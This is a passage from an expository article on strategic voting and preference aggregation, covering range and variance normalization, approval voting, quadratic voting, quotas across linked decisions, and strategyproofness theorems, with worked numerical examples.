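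Another of Smith's examples shows more clearly that a score between the extremes can be the best strategy. In an election with three candidates, one voter's scores are known to be 0, 0.798 and 0.618, a second voter's are random, and the third voter has utilities of 1, 0.832 and 0. In 25 million simulated elections, the third voter's best score for the candidate valued at 0.832 was about 0.58. That score gave an expected utility of 0.851, compared with 0.844 for the honest score and about 0.836 for either extreme. When Smith added another random voter and changed the numbers slightly, a middle score was still best, but it beat the better of the two extremes by only 0.004.

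An intermediate grade can also be a voter's best choice when all the other voters are strategic. Nuñez and Laslier show this with an example of seven strategic voters, each giving grades from 0 to 2. Two of them have utilities of 0, 6 and 1 for the three candidates, and give them grades of 0, 2 and 1. The last voter is indifferent between several ballots and picks one at random, so the others can't be sure of the totals. A fair lottery breaks ties. If one of the two voters changes the third candidate's grade to 0 or 2, that voter's expected utility is 1. If the grade stays at 1, it is 1.11, because the voter's favourite then has some chance of winning a three-way tie. All seven are playing a best reply, and any other ballot would be worse for these two.

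An earlier version of their paper, *Overstating*, adds that even in small electorates, allowing more grades has little effect on which candidates can win. So although strategic members of a small committee may give more moderate ratings than strategic voters in a large electorate, that alone is no reason to expect the committee to make better decisions.

### When people divide goods, and when they cannot lie

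People can also use relative utilitarianism to divide goods, such as land or computing time, in which case they have infinitely many options to score. *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) studies a game in which each person reports a utility function over bundles of goods and the rule maximises the sum of the range-normalized reports. People can lie, as long as the function they report is increasing and has constant or diminishing returns.

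Sobel compared the results with a market in which everyone gets the same amount of play money, prices balance supply and demand, and nobody can demand more of a good than exists. Any allocation this market could reach with people's true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the lying game. Under some further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which people don't randomise.

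With one good and two people, the market gives each person half, and lying can lead to the same split. Suppose one person's true utility for a share x is √x and the other's is x. If both report honestly, the first gets a quarter and the second gets three quarters, and their utilities sum to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. But either person can secure half by claiming to care a lot about the first half of the good and hardly at all about the rest. They would lose part of that half only if the other person reported a utility that rose even more steeply over more than half of the good, which is impossible for a function limited to the range from 0 to 1. If both people lie this way, they split the good equally, and the sum of their true utilities falls to 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21.

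Exaggeration reduces welfare somewhat here, but nobody envies anyone else's bundle, since everyone could have bought it with the same play money. The group loses the influence that differences in people's utilities had on the honest result. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had already proved that for two people the same market allocations are equilibrium outcomes under several bargaining rules, including John Nash's.

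Even a perfect lie detector would not solve the problem. Range normalization gives some preferences more influence than others, so people who can't lie would still have a reason to change what they want. If A and B are ahead, and Dora could make herself despise B, she would honestly report 1, 0 and 0. By her present standards, that would improve the expected result by the same 59%. Political outrage and black-and-white thinking might be examples of this, although that is speculation, and people have many other reasons to be outraged. An artificial agent that could edit its own goals could change its preferences more directly.

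### How much intensity an approval ballot can carry

Some people think the collapse into approval voting is tolerable. Approval voting is a respectable rule, and which options a person gives the top rating still depends partly on how strongly they feel. When the chances are equal, for example, Dora gives B a 1 only if its utility to her is at least 0.5.

When many voters each approve the options whose utility is above their own threshold, the approval totals can come close to those from honest range-normalized scores. This happens if thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to utilities. Someone whose utility for B is 0.6 then has a 60% chance of approving B, so on average B gets the same total as it would from honest scores. But voters base their thresholds on beliefs about the race, and people who read the same polls tend to have similar ones. If everyone's threshold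 is 0.89, a utility of 0.8 counts for no more than a utility of 0.1, because neither is high enough for approval.

In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulated approval-voting elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters each. Voters received noisy information about the candidates' support, estimated the chances of the various ties, and approved every candidate they expected to gain from approving. The candidate with the highest sum of utilities won a large share of the elections, whether voters made these calculations or simply approved every candidate they valued above their own average. That candidate won more often than under plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate.

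Voters are more likely to approve their second choice when they like it more. In one set of simulations, voters who ranked x second placed it, on average, three quarters of the way up from their worst candidate to their best. The average was halfway for z and a quarter of the way for y. About 87% of the voters who ranked x second approved it, compared with about 50% for z and 12% for y. The approval rates exaggerate the differences between the candidates but keep the same order.

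Lehtinen's result depends on his simulated voters being unsure how the race stood. When he made them much more confident, the chances of all three ties came out as exactly zero in about 42% of the elections in one setting. Voters facing those zero chances approved only their favourite, and the results resembled those of a plurality vote in which nobody is strategic. Lehtinen considers so much confidence unrealistic, given the margin of error of ordinary polls. Better information could also make results worse. When voters' information reflected how strongly other people felt, more of them decided their favourite had little chance and approved their second choice too, regardless of how much they liked that candidate, and the candidate with the highest total utility won less often. Results were also generally worse with only 21 voters.

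This conflicts less with Laslier's theorem than it might seem. Laslier's voters know the expected scores, and his electorate grows until a few ties are far more likely than all the others. Lehtinen's voters think several different ties are possible, so the strength of their preferences still affects their decisions. So the case for tolerating the collapse is stronger when people are moderately unsure who will win, and weaker when everyone can see the same two frontrunners. Lehtinen also compares only with simpler approval ballots and plurality voting, which doesn't measure how much worse strategic approvals are than honest scores.

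### What honest raters lose

All of this assumes that everyone draws the line strategically. In a mixed group, people who exaggerate have more influence on the total than honest raters, as Ann did when she alone wrote 10. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an extreme example on a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight voters rate A one point above B, one voter gives A 0 and B 100, and B wins by two points.

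Rescaling prevents this when there are only two options, since each of the 98 would then rate A a full point above B. The problem returns if there is a third option, C, that everybody dislikes. If the 98 honestly score A at 1, B at 0.99 and C at 0, and the last voter gives 1 to B and 0 to the others, B wins by 98.02 to 98.

A less lopsided example shows how few exaggerators it takes to change the winner. Suppose 55 people have Dora's utilities and 45 have them with A and B swapped, valuing B at 1 and A at 0.6.

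| Who exaggerates | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 82 | 78 | A |
| 7 supporters of B | 77.8 | 78 | B |
| All 45 supporters of B | 55 | 78 | B |
| Everybody | 55 | 45 | A |

A is the better option for the group, and it wins when everyone is honest or when everyone exaggerates. But if seven people cut their score for A to 0 while the rest stay honest, B wins. The worst case for the honest majority occurs when only some people exaggerate, which the equivalence theorem does not cover. How common such mixed groups are depends on how people fill in their forms.

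One response to extreme ratings is to allow only scores of zero and one, so that nobody accidentally weakens their ballot by giving a score in between. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) reports this argument but rejects it, maintaining that voters should always be free to give a score that is not in their strategic interest. A voter may want to say that a candidate is decent but not excellent, even if that means losing some influence.

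Removing the middle scores would not help the honest voters in the example much. Everyone values their second choice at 0.6, above their average of 0.53, so voters who approve every option above their average would all approve both A and B, which would tie at 100 approvals each. A single supporter of B could then decide the election by withdrawing approval from A, whereas seven had to exaggerate with the middle scores. According to Laslier, the political scientist Richard Niemi complained in 1984 that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically", because a voter has several sincere ballots to choose from.

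*Utilitarian Approval Voting* (2026) proposes that voters rate the candidates and a mechanism, rather than the voter, choose the threshold above which a rating counts as an approval. This would help people who don't follow the polls, but anyone who can predict the threshold can still change a rating to move a candidate across it. If the mechanism used each person's own average, a supporter of B who honestly rates A at 0.6 could withdraw the approval by writing 0.49. An organiser who wants to discourage large claims has to penalise them, for instance by dividing each person's scores by their spread, which is larger for a ballot of 1, 0 and 0 than for Dora's honest one.

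## Fixing the spread of ratings or charging for strength

Variance normalization divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. The standard deviation is 0.41 for Dora's honest scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and 0.47 for her exaggerated scores of 1, 0 and 0. After the division, exaggerating widens the gap between A and B from 0.97 to 2.12 but narrows the gap between A and C from 2.43 to 2.12. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile for Dora depends on which contests she expects to be close.

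### A cube and a sphere

Dora's expected gain from a ballot was a sum over pairs of options. If we collect the terms that contain each score, the sum becomes

s(A) × g(A) + s(B) × g(B) + s(C) × g(C),

where g(i) is the sum, over every other option j, of p(i, j) × [u(i) − u(j)]. Each g(i) is what Dora gains by giving option i one more point. Together they form the gradient of her expected gain. They always add up to zero, because every pair enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

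Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, uses the same sum and treats the ballots that a rule allows as a shape in a space with one axis for each option. The best ballot is the point of this shape farthest in the direction of the gradient. Scores between 0 and 1 form a cube, so the best ballot is at a corner. If everyone's scores must instead have the same spread, and we subtract each ballot's average, which doesn't change who wins, the allowed ballots form a sphere. The farthest point of a sphere in any direction lies straight out from the centre in that direction, so Dora's best scores are proportional to the gradient.

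If all pairs have the same chance p of being in contention, and there are n options with an average utility of ū for Dora, then

g(i) = p × n × [u(i) − ū].

The gradient is then proportional to Dora's true utilities minus their average. She does best by reporting honestly, although she still wants to win as much as before.

The table below repeats the two situations from the discussion of fixed scales. Each score is measured from its ballot's average, and each ballot is then scaled so that the squares of its scores add up to 1.

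| Scores for A, B, C | Equal chances | A and B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.09, −0.75 (honest) | 0.712 | 0.371 |
| 0.41, 0.41, −0.82 (B as good as A) | 0.653 | 0.196 |
| 0.82, −0.41, −0.41 (B as bad as C) | 0.572 | 0.514 |
| 0.81, −0.50, −0.31 (B worse than C) | 0.508 | 0.519 |

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalization in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). Semin Kim proved that if the options are symmetric in advance, and the voters are too, there is a cardinal rule without payments that gives nobody a reason to lie and outperforms every ordinal rule.

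### When two options lead

With the chances in the last column (0.8 for A and B, 0.1 for each other pair), the gradient is (0.42, −0.26, −0.16). Dora's best ballot therefore puts B below C, even though she prefers B to C. This ballot gains her 40% more than an honest one would.

The further Dora rates C from the average, the less of her allowed spread is left for separating A from B. If C is unlikely to win, she therefore moves C towards the middle and lowers B. Once the chance of a contest between A and B exceeds about 73%, she rates B below C, even though she prefers B. This reversal gains her little more than rating B and C equally would, but on a fixed scale with three options she would never need to reverse her true order.

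An organiser could restore honesty by measuring spread differently, rescaling each ballot so that the sum over all pairs of p(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j)]² is the same for everyone. A gap of a given size then uses up the most of this sum in the contest where it is most useful. The two effects cancel exactly, so a voter does best by reporting gaps proportional to the true ones. With the chances in Dora's last column, honesty is worth 0.514 to her and the ballot of 1, 0 and 0 only 0.443. But the organiser has to know the chances p(i, j), and all the voters have to believe in the same ones.

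The voting theorist Jameson Quinn objects that the assumption of shared beliefs of this kind is far from true in practice, and that variance normalization encourages an especially harmful kind of strategic voting. An example with 100 voters shows how harmful it can be. Fifty-one prefer A to B, 46 prefer B to A, and all 97 rank C last. The other three want C and are indifferent between A and B. If the 97 are sure that only A and B can win, they rate C exactly halfway between them.

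| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 for A | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 46 for B | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 for C | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.82 |
| Total | 2.31 | −4.76 | 2.45 |

Option C wins, although 97% of the voters rank it last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same voters could have given C a 0 without reducing their influence on the contest between A and B, and C would have finished with three points. If the 97 had expected this result, they would have rated C lower, but they vote only once.

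Smith's analysis suggests that large elections push voters towards such ballots. If a million people each vote independently for one of two candidates, with a known 51% chance of choosing the first, the probability that a single vote decides the result is about 10⁻⁹⁰. As in Laslier's model, one contest is then vastly more likely than the others to be decided by a single vote. On a sphere, a rational voter would reveal almost nothing about their opinion of anyone but the two frontrunners. Smith's paper also gives a reason to be cautious about this argument. If nobody knows the 51% figure and every level of support is equally likely, the chance of deciding the result is roughly one in a million. People who are unsure of the polls therefore have more reason to keep their ballots close to the truth.

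Quinn also thinks resistance to strategy matters less than how good the winners are. By that standard, fixing the spread has a small advantage when voters are honest. *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting* looks for the best way to count ratings of three options when voters are honest and their utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best rule's scores stay within 7.5% of those in range voting, and this gap matches the difference between a fixed spread and a fixed range. The rule does better than range voting only if more than about 91% of voters are honest.

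### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) make the fullest case for variance normalization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They argue from fairness and don't mention lying. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory influence in proportion to how much she believes it. The theories take the place of raters. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from that uniform valuation.

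With straight-line distance, equal say means equal standard deviations. If distance is instead the largest difference on any one option, equal say means equal ranges. If it is the sum of the differences on all the options, equal say means equal average distances from the median option. The authors admit that this argument alone doesn't settle the choice.

They give another argument against equal ranges. Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Even at 1% confidence, this means Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. Equalising the standard deviation instead reduces the influence of a theory that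 sorts all options into two categories, and of a rater who does the same. With ten options, someone who gives five 1s and five 0s has a standard deviation of 0.5, while someone who gives one 1, one 0 and eight scores of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.22. After equalising, the second rater's best and worst options are more than twice as far apart as the first rater's.

MacAskill and colleagues also consider how much a tiny increase in confidence in a theory would improve the expected outcome by that theory's own standards. If we start out completely uncertain about how confidence is divided among the theories, only variance normalization makes this gain the same for every theory. That uncertainty has much the same role here as equal chances did in Dora's case.

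Equal say may be the wrong goal, since more may be at stake under some theories than others, and some people may care more than others. But an organiser generally can't find out whether this is so without charging people money, as Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl note in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*.

### Point budgets

If an organiser rescales the ratings for each decision separately, nobody can show that one decision matters more to them than another. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the spread of ratings across all the decisions a person might face. They also prove that rescaling each decision separately can lead to cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. In practice, an organiser can cover several decisions at once by giving each person the same number of points to divide among those decisions.

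The simplest budget is linear, meaning that twice the points have twice the effect. Suppose a town is deciding how much road and park to build, and a voter values another kilometre of road at 3 and another hectare of park at 4. She has 100 points, and each point adds one kilometre or one hectare to the plan. She puts them all into parks, which is worth 400 to her, because an even split is worth only 350. She would do the same if she valued roads at 3.9 or at nothing. Like the cube, the set of ways to spend a linear budget has corners, and at each corner a voter spends everything on one issue.

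*Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes a rescaling method with a similar problem. The method divides each person's utilities by the gap between their utility from their best result and their average utility if a randomly chosen person decides. This fixes the average distance between your favourite and everyone's favourites, so you can increase the distance between your favourite and its strongest rival by claiming to like the weaker rivals more than you do.

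Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser solved the problem of the linear budget in 1979 by making influence equal to the square root of the points spent. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) describes the scheme. The government proposes an amount of each public good. Each citizen requests increases or decreases, and the squares of these changes can't add up to more than the citizen's points. The government adds the requests to its proposal and asks again, until the requests cancel out.

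Under this rule our voter asks for 6 more kilometres of road and 8 more hectares of park, which use 36 and 64 points. Together they are worth 6 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 50 to her. Spending all 100 points on parks would get her only 10 hectares, worth 40. Each further unit of road or park takes more points than the last, so she stops when the points needed for the next unit of each are in the ratio of 3 to 4. Her requests are then in the same ratio as her true values, and the quadratic budget has put them back on a sphere.

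She doesn't need to guess what other people will do, because every request changes the plan by a known amount. This makes the scheme more robust than variance normalization in an election, but it works only for quantities that the government can adjust in small steps. It also assumes that citizens treat each round as the last. Someone who expects several rounds might ask for something she doesn't want to influence others' later requests. Because everyone has the same number of points, a person who values roads at 300 and parks at 400 would ask for the same 6 and 8.

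When decisions are yes-or-no, a voter again has to guess how likely her influence is to decide each one. Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a road, which is worth 3 to her, and a park, which is worth 4. She thinks a unit of influence is twice as likely to decide the vote on the road, so her best requests are in the ratio of 3 × 2 to 4 × 1. She puts 69 of her 100 points on the road, although she cares more about the park.

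### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting applies the same price to a single choice between two options. Voters buy as many votes as they like, including fractions of a vote, and x votes cost x². If a voter's gap between the options is v, and each vote has a chance p of changing the result, her expected net gain is

p × v × x − x²,

which is highest at x = p × v / 2. Let Ann prefer X by 1 again, while Ben and Cal each prefer Y by 0.7, and let all three think that p is 0.2. Ann buys 0.1 votes and the others buy 0.07 each, so Y wins by 0.14 to 0.10, as it should. If Ann bought 0.5 votes to win, she would pay 0.25 for an expected gain of 0.1.

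Tideman and Plassmann explain why the price should be the square of the number of votes. Ann's x votes change the result only if the others' lead for Y is smaller than x. If all small leads are equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to x, and so is the average loss she causes the others when it happens. The expected harm is therefore proportional to x², so a squared price makes her pay in proportion to the harm. Some proposals for payments in AI fine-tuning also charge people for the harm they cause others.

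Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that no other kind of price works for every set of voters, even if they all agree about p. If x votes cost xᵃ, the number a person buys is proportional to v raised to the power 1/(a − 1), which equals v only when a is 2. The next table counts Ben and Cal as 1 each and includes the case where Ann's gap is 2, which makes X the better choice for the group.

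| Price of x votes | Ann's gap is 1 | Ann's gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x to the power 1.1 | X wins, 35 to 2 | X wins, about 36,000 to 2 |
| x squared | Y wins, 2 to 1.43 | X wins, 2.86 to 2 |
| x to the power 11 | Y wins, 2 to 1.04 | Y wins, 2 to 1.11 |

A nearly linear price makes the most intense voter a dictator, and a very steep one turns the vote into a head count.

Because payments in money would favour the rich, Lalley and Weyl suggest giving everyone an equal stock of "voice credits" to spend over many votes. They assume that the community considers this distribution fair, and that the best decision is the one with the greatest total value in credits. These assumptions settle by agreement how to compare different people's preferences. Equal stocks also mean that people who care intensely about every issue have no more credits to spend than people who care little about any.

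Agreement about p is harder to secure. If Ann thinks p is 0.3 instead of 0.2, she buys 0.15 votes and X wins. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, argues that such errors tend to favour the underdog, because supporters of the side expected to lose take their own preference as a sign that the race may be closer than it looks and so buy more votes. In his examples, this never wasted more than 5% of the possible welfare. The paper relies on approximations rather than full proofs, and Weyl's stated confidence in its results ranges from 75% to 90% or more.

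Voters don't have to agree exactly about p if the electorate is large and each person's preferences are an independent draw from a known distribution. In a longer paper, also called *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected waste then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. Most voters buy votes nearly in proportion to their gaps. But when one side is ahead on average, an extreme enough voter on the other side would buy enough votes to win almost single-handedly. The chance that such a voter exists is only about 1/N, but the threat keeps everyone else buying votes. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extend the idea to more than two options by having each person pay the rest of the group the square of the support or opposition they express for each option.

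Collusion is a more serious problem. If two people who each prefer X by 0.5 take Ann's place and act separately, they buy 0.05 votes each and lose 0.14 to 0.10. If they agree to count each other's gains as their own, each buys 0.1 votes, and X wins 0.20 to 0.14. In general, Weyl shows that a group of M people who act together buys M times as many votes as its members would separately. Ann alone could get the same advantage by registering under two names.

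Weyl estimates that three to seven colluders with extreme preferences might distort a referendum in California if nobody else suspected them. He expects the temptation to let the others pay to limit such groups. In one of his calculations, a group would need nearly 100 members before nobody had a reason to back out, and a conspiracy that large is harder to hide. A person using fake accounts has no partners who might back out.

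### Linking many decisions

In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed a method that doesn't need prices. An organiser who knows how often people have strong preferences can ask them about many similar decisions and require each person's reports to match those frequencies.

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about each of ten decisions. Each has a gap of 3 in about half the decisions and a gap of 1 in the rest, independently of the other. They label each preference strong or weak, the stronger label wins, and a coin toss settles ties. With no limit on "strong" labels, both would write "strong" ten times, and a coin toss would settle every decision. Suppose the organiser instead lets each of them write "strong" only five times. If Ann labels a weak preference strong, she has to label a strong one weak.

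If Ann answers "strong", she wins three quarters of the time, because Ben answers "weak" in half of the cases and she wins the coin toss in half of the others. If she answers "weak", she wins one quarter of the time. The possibilities for one strong and one weak preference are as follows.

| Ann's labels | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Honest | 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| Swapped | 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5 |
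| No quota, always "strong" | 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 |

Honesty is Ann's best policy here, and both people are better off than they would be without the quota.

The quota sometimes forces people to lie. Ann might care strongly about seven of the ten decisions but have only five labels for them. With ten decisions, about 12% of her labels would have to be wrong on average, but with a thousand, only about 1.3% would. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results get arbitrarily close to those that honest reports would have produced.

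Their proof requires the decisions to be independent copies of one another and the organiser to know how often each kind of preference occurs. If Ann cares strongly about 80% of the decisions while the organiser assumes 50%, adding more decisions will not reduce the error. Decisions that differ in closeness cause the same problem here as they did for Dora. With only two people, a "strong" label raises Ann's chance of winning by one half whatever Ben writes, so she has no reason to predict what he will write. But if a hundred people vote and some decisions are clearly lopsided, she will save her five labels for the close ones, even if she cares more about the others.

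## What the theorems say about honest reports of intensity

Quadratic voting charges people for expressing stronger preferences, and quotas need many similar decisions. If an organiser has only one decision to make, between two options, and can't charge anybody, then no rule can use intensity without giving someone a reason to lie, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose that, with everyone else's reports fixed, X wins if Ann reports a gap of 5 in its favour, but Y wins if she reports a gap of 1. If her true gap is 1, she does better by reporting 5, so the rule isn't strategyproof. A strategyproof rule must therefore give the same result for every gap she could report in favour of X, and likewise for every gap in favour of Y. The same constraint applies when the rule uses chance. If Ann prefers X, her best report is the one that gives X the highest probability of winning, whatever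 her true gap, so every report in favour of X must give it the same probability.

Majority voting meets this condition. It also maximises social welfare if we range-normalize utilities, rescaling each voter's to run from 0 to 1, because the gap between the two options is then 1 for everyone. It does not always maximise welfare when utilities are measured in a shared unit, since some voters' gaps can then be larger than others'.

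The copying argument also works for three or more options if the rule involves no chance. Suppose two reports rank the options in the same order but lead to different winners. Everyone with that order prefers the same one of the two winners, so a person whose honest report leads to the other winner would do better by copying the report that leads to the preferred one. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) makes the same point about rules for handing out goods, and adds that the argument is less straightforward when the result is a lottery.

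### From one dictator to a random one

A strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance can therefore use only rankings. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win and raters may have any ranking, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, quotes the 1973 version of the theorem, in which every other scheme "is subject to individual manipulation".

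The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two raters, Ruth and Omar, and three options. Once Ruth has reported, the options that can still win, depending on Omar's report, make up Omar's menu. If the rule is strategyproof, his honest report must get him the best option on the menu. One can also show that the menu always includes Ruth's favourite, and that her favourite is the only part of her report that affects the menu.

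Suppose Ruth's favourite is A, and Omar's menu contains A and B but not C. If Omar likes C best and B second, B wins. If Ruth prefers C to B, she could then make C win by claiming it is her favourite, which would put it on the menu. A strategyproof rule can't allow this, so Omar's menu must contain either Ruth's favourite alone or every option. A similar argument shows that the same one of these two cases must hold whatever Ruth's favourite is. Ruth is the dictator in the first case, and Omar is in the second.

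The theorem rules out adding up ratings, with or without rescaling, along with approval voting and the Borda count. It doesn't apply if only two options can win, if people pay for influence, or if their preferences have a restricted shape, as median rules require. It also doesn't show how often anyone could gain by lying.

More rules are strategyproof if they can use lotteries. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that every strategyproof lottery based on rankings is a mixture of unilateral rules, in which only one person's ballot matters, and duple rules, in which only two fixed options can win. The lottery draws one of these rules at random, independently of the ballots, and that rule decides the outcome. If the lottery must also never pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers, it has to be a random dictatorship, in which each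 person has a fixed probability of being the dictator. If we further require that no other lottery would be better for everyone before the draw, the same person must always be the dictator.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from rankings to ballots of any kind. He assumed that there are finitely many options, people and possible ballots, and that each person, whatever their utilities, has a ballot that is best no matter what the others do. When people use such ballots, the rule is again a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Scoring options in whole numbers from 0 to 10 satisfies the first assumption, since three options, for example, allow only 1,331 ballots. The theorem rules out deciding any single result by comparing the strength of Ann's preference with Ben's. If chance selects a pair of options, the two-option proof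 applies, so intensity can matter only when chance selects a single person's ballot.

The theorem doesn't cover a form that accepts any decimal, because that form has infinitely many possible ballots. Aanund Hylland dealt with this case in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof of his result. The result applies when there are at least three options and people compare lotteries by expected utility. Each person must have a single favourite and may report any utilities from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. If everyone has the same favourite, it must win for certain, a condition called unanimity. The only strategyproof rules that meet these conditions are random dictatorships, so the numbers people report for their other options have no effect.

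Dutta and colleagues illustrate how much utility a random dictatorship can lose with an example of 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and they all rank the remaining option second. A random dictatorship picks the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, so it never picks this shared second choice. If every voter values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, the second choice has a total utility of 990, while the winner has 1.

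### A lottery that rewards honesty

If the organiser gives up unanimity, intensity can count. For example, the organiser could pick one rater at random and draw a number q between 0 and 1. If the rater's reported utility for the middle option is above q, that option wins. Otherwise the rater's best option wins with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q. If the rater is Dora, who values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, and she reports honestly, B wins whenever q is below 0.6.

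If the organiser picks Dora, she gets either B, worth 0.6 to her, or a gamble worth q. An honest report of 0.6 gets her B when q is below 0.6 and the gamble when q is above it, which is what she wants. If she reported 0.8 and q came out at 0.7, she would get B instead of a gamble worth 0.7. Since only one person's ballot counts, she doesn't have to guess what other people will report.

However, this lottery keeps people honest only if the organiser already knows how they rank the options. Otherwise, Dora could call A her middle option and give it 0.99, and A would then win about 99% of the time. *Responsive Lotteries* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes a quadratic lottery that removes this incentive. One way to run it is to use the lottery above with probability 1/3, pick the rater's best option with probability 1/2, and pick the middle option with probability 1/6. If the rater reports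 x for the middle option, the chances are (4 − x²)/6 for the best, (1 + 2x)/6 for the middle and (1 − x)²/6 for the worst.

| Dora's report for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.767 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.607 | 0.367 | 0.027 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.800 |

Claiming that B is better than A can't get her more than 0.8 either.

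For any number of options, Feige and Tennenholtz offer a lottery based on the same kind of sphere as variance normalization. It fixes the average and spread of the rater's scores, then turns them into probabilities. For Dora, the chances are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, close to those in the quadratic lottery. In an election, fixing the spread tempted her to save her influence for the contest between the frontrunners. This lottery has no frontrunners for her to focus on, because a percentage point of probability is worth the same to her whatever other people report.

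Hylland's theorem doesn't apply to these lotteries because they violate unanimity. If everyone shared Dora's utilities, the quadratic lottery would still pick B 37% of the time and C almost 3% of the time. An organiser could use the quadratic lottery 1% of the time and otherwise pick a random person's favourite. That would almost restore unanimity and keep honesty the only best report, but it would make the benefit of honesty 100 times smaller. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà describe a large class of other strategyproof lotteries.

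### How much welfare honesty costs

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, measure how much social welfare such rules can guarantee. They range-normalize everyone's utilities, then divide the expected total utility under a rule by the total utility of the best option. A rule's guarantee is the lowest this ratio can be for any set of utilities. Picking the option with the highest sum of range-normalized scores would have a guarantee of 1 if everyone were honest. The table shows the guarantees when there are three options and many raters.

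| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0.333 |
| Random person's favourite | 0.5 |
| Majority vote between two random options | 0.5 |
| Best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| Quadratic lottery 71% of the time, random favourite 29% | at least 0.660 |
| Best strategyproof rule that uses one random person's scores | 0.660 to 0.750 |
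| Any strategyproof rule | below 0.94 |

The mixture in the sixth row beats every strategyproof rule based on rankings, so information about intensity has some value even when the rule must give no one a reason to lie. But the proven advantage is small, and the results cover only worst cases, so they don't show how the rules compare for typical preferences.

Rankings omit the intensity of preferences, as an example with three raters shows. One rater ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. These rankings are symmetric, so a rule that uses only rankings and favours no rater or option must give each option a one-third chance. Suppose the first two raters care only about their favourites, while the third likes A almost as much as C. If each rater's favourite counts as 1, A's total is nearly 2, and B and C have about 1 each. The lottery's expected total is about 4/3,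 two thirds of A's total.

The bound of 0.94 comes from another example with three raters. The first two like B best and C least, and the third likes C best and B least. The first rater values A at 0.7, and the other two value it at 0.8. The totals are 2.3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A rule that guarantees 94% of the highest total must pick A at least 54% of the time, so the first rater's expected utility is at most 0.838. If that rater claims that A is nearly worthless, B has the highest reported total. To guarantee 94% of that total, the rule must give the first rater a true expected utility of at least 0.88. The first rater therefore gains by lying, so a strategyproof rule can't guarantee 94%.

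With many options, the guarantees are far worse. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen propose a rule for m options that picks any option at random three quarters of the time and otherwise picks at random from one person's top √m. This guarantees a share of 0.37/m^(3/4), or about 0.2% with 1,000 options. They also prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings or on one random person's scores can guarantee more than a constant times m^(−2/3), or about 5% with 1,000 options. The paper doesn't settle whether rules that use scores in other ways could do much better.

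### Tolerating small gains from lying

An organiser may not need perfect strategyproofness, only a rule under which no one can gain more than ε by lying. A slight change to the two-option argument then shows that if Ann's true gap is v, no stronger report can raise her chance of getting X by more than ε/v. With ε = 0.01, this limit is one percentage point if her gap is 1, but 50 points if her gap is 0.02. An almost strategyproof rule can therefore treat a very weak preference differently from a strong one, but it can't distinguish much between strong preferences.

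In the proof of the 94% bound, the liar gains at least 0.88 − 0.838 = 0.042, so with three raters the bound still holds if the organiser tolerates gains from lying of up to 0.04. The tolerable gain is smaller in larger groups, because the proof replaces each rater with many identical copies, and the gains tolerated for all the copies add up.

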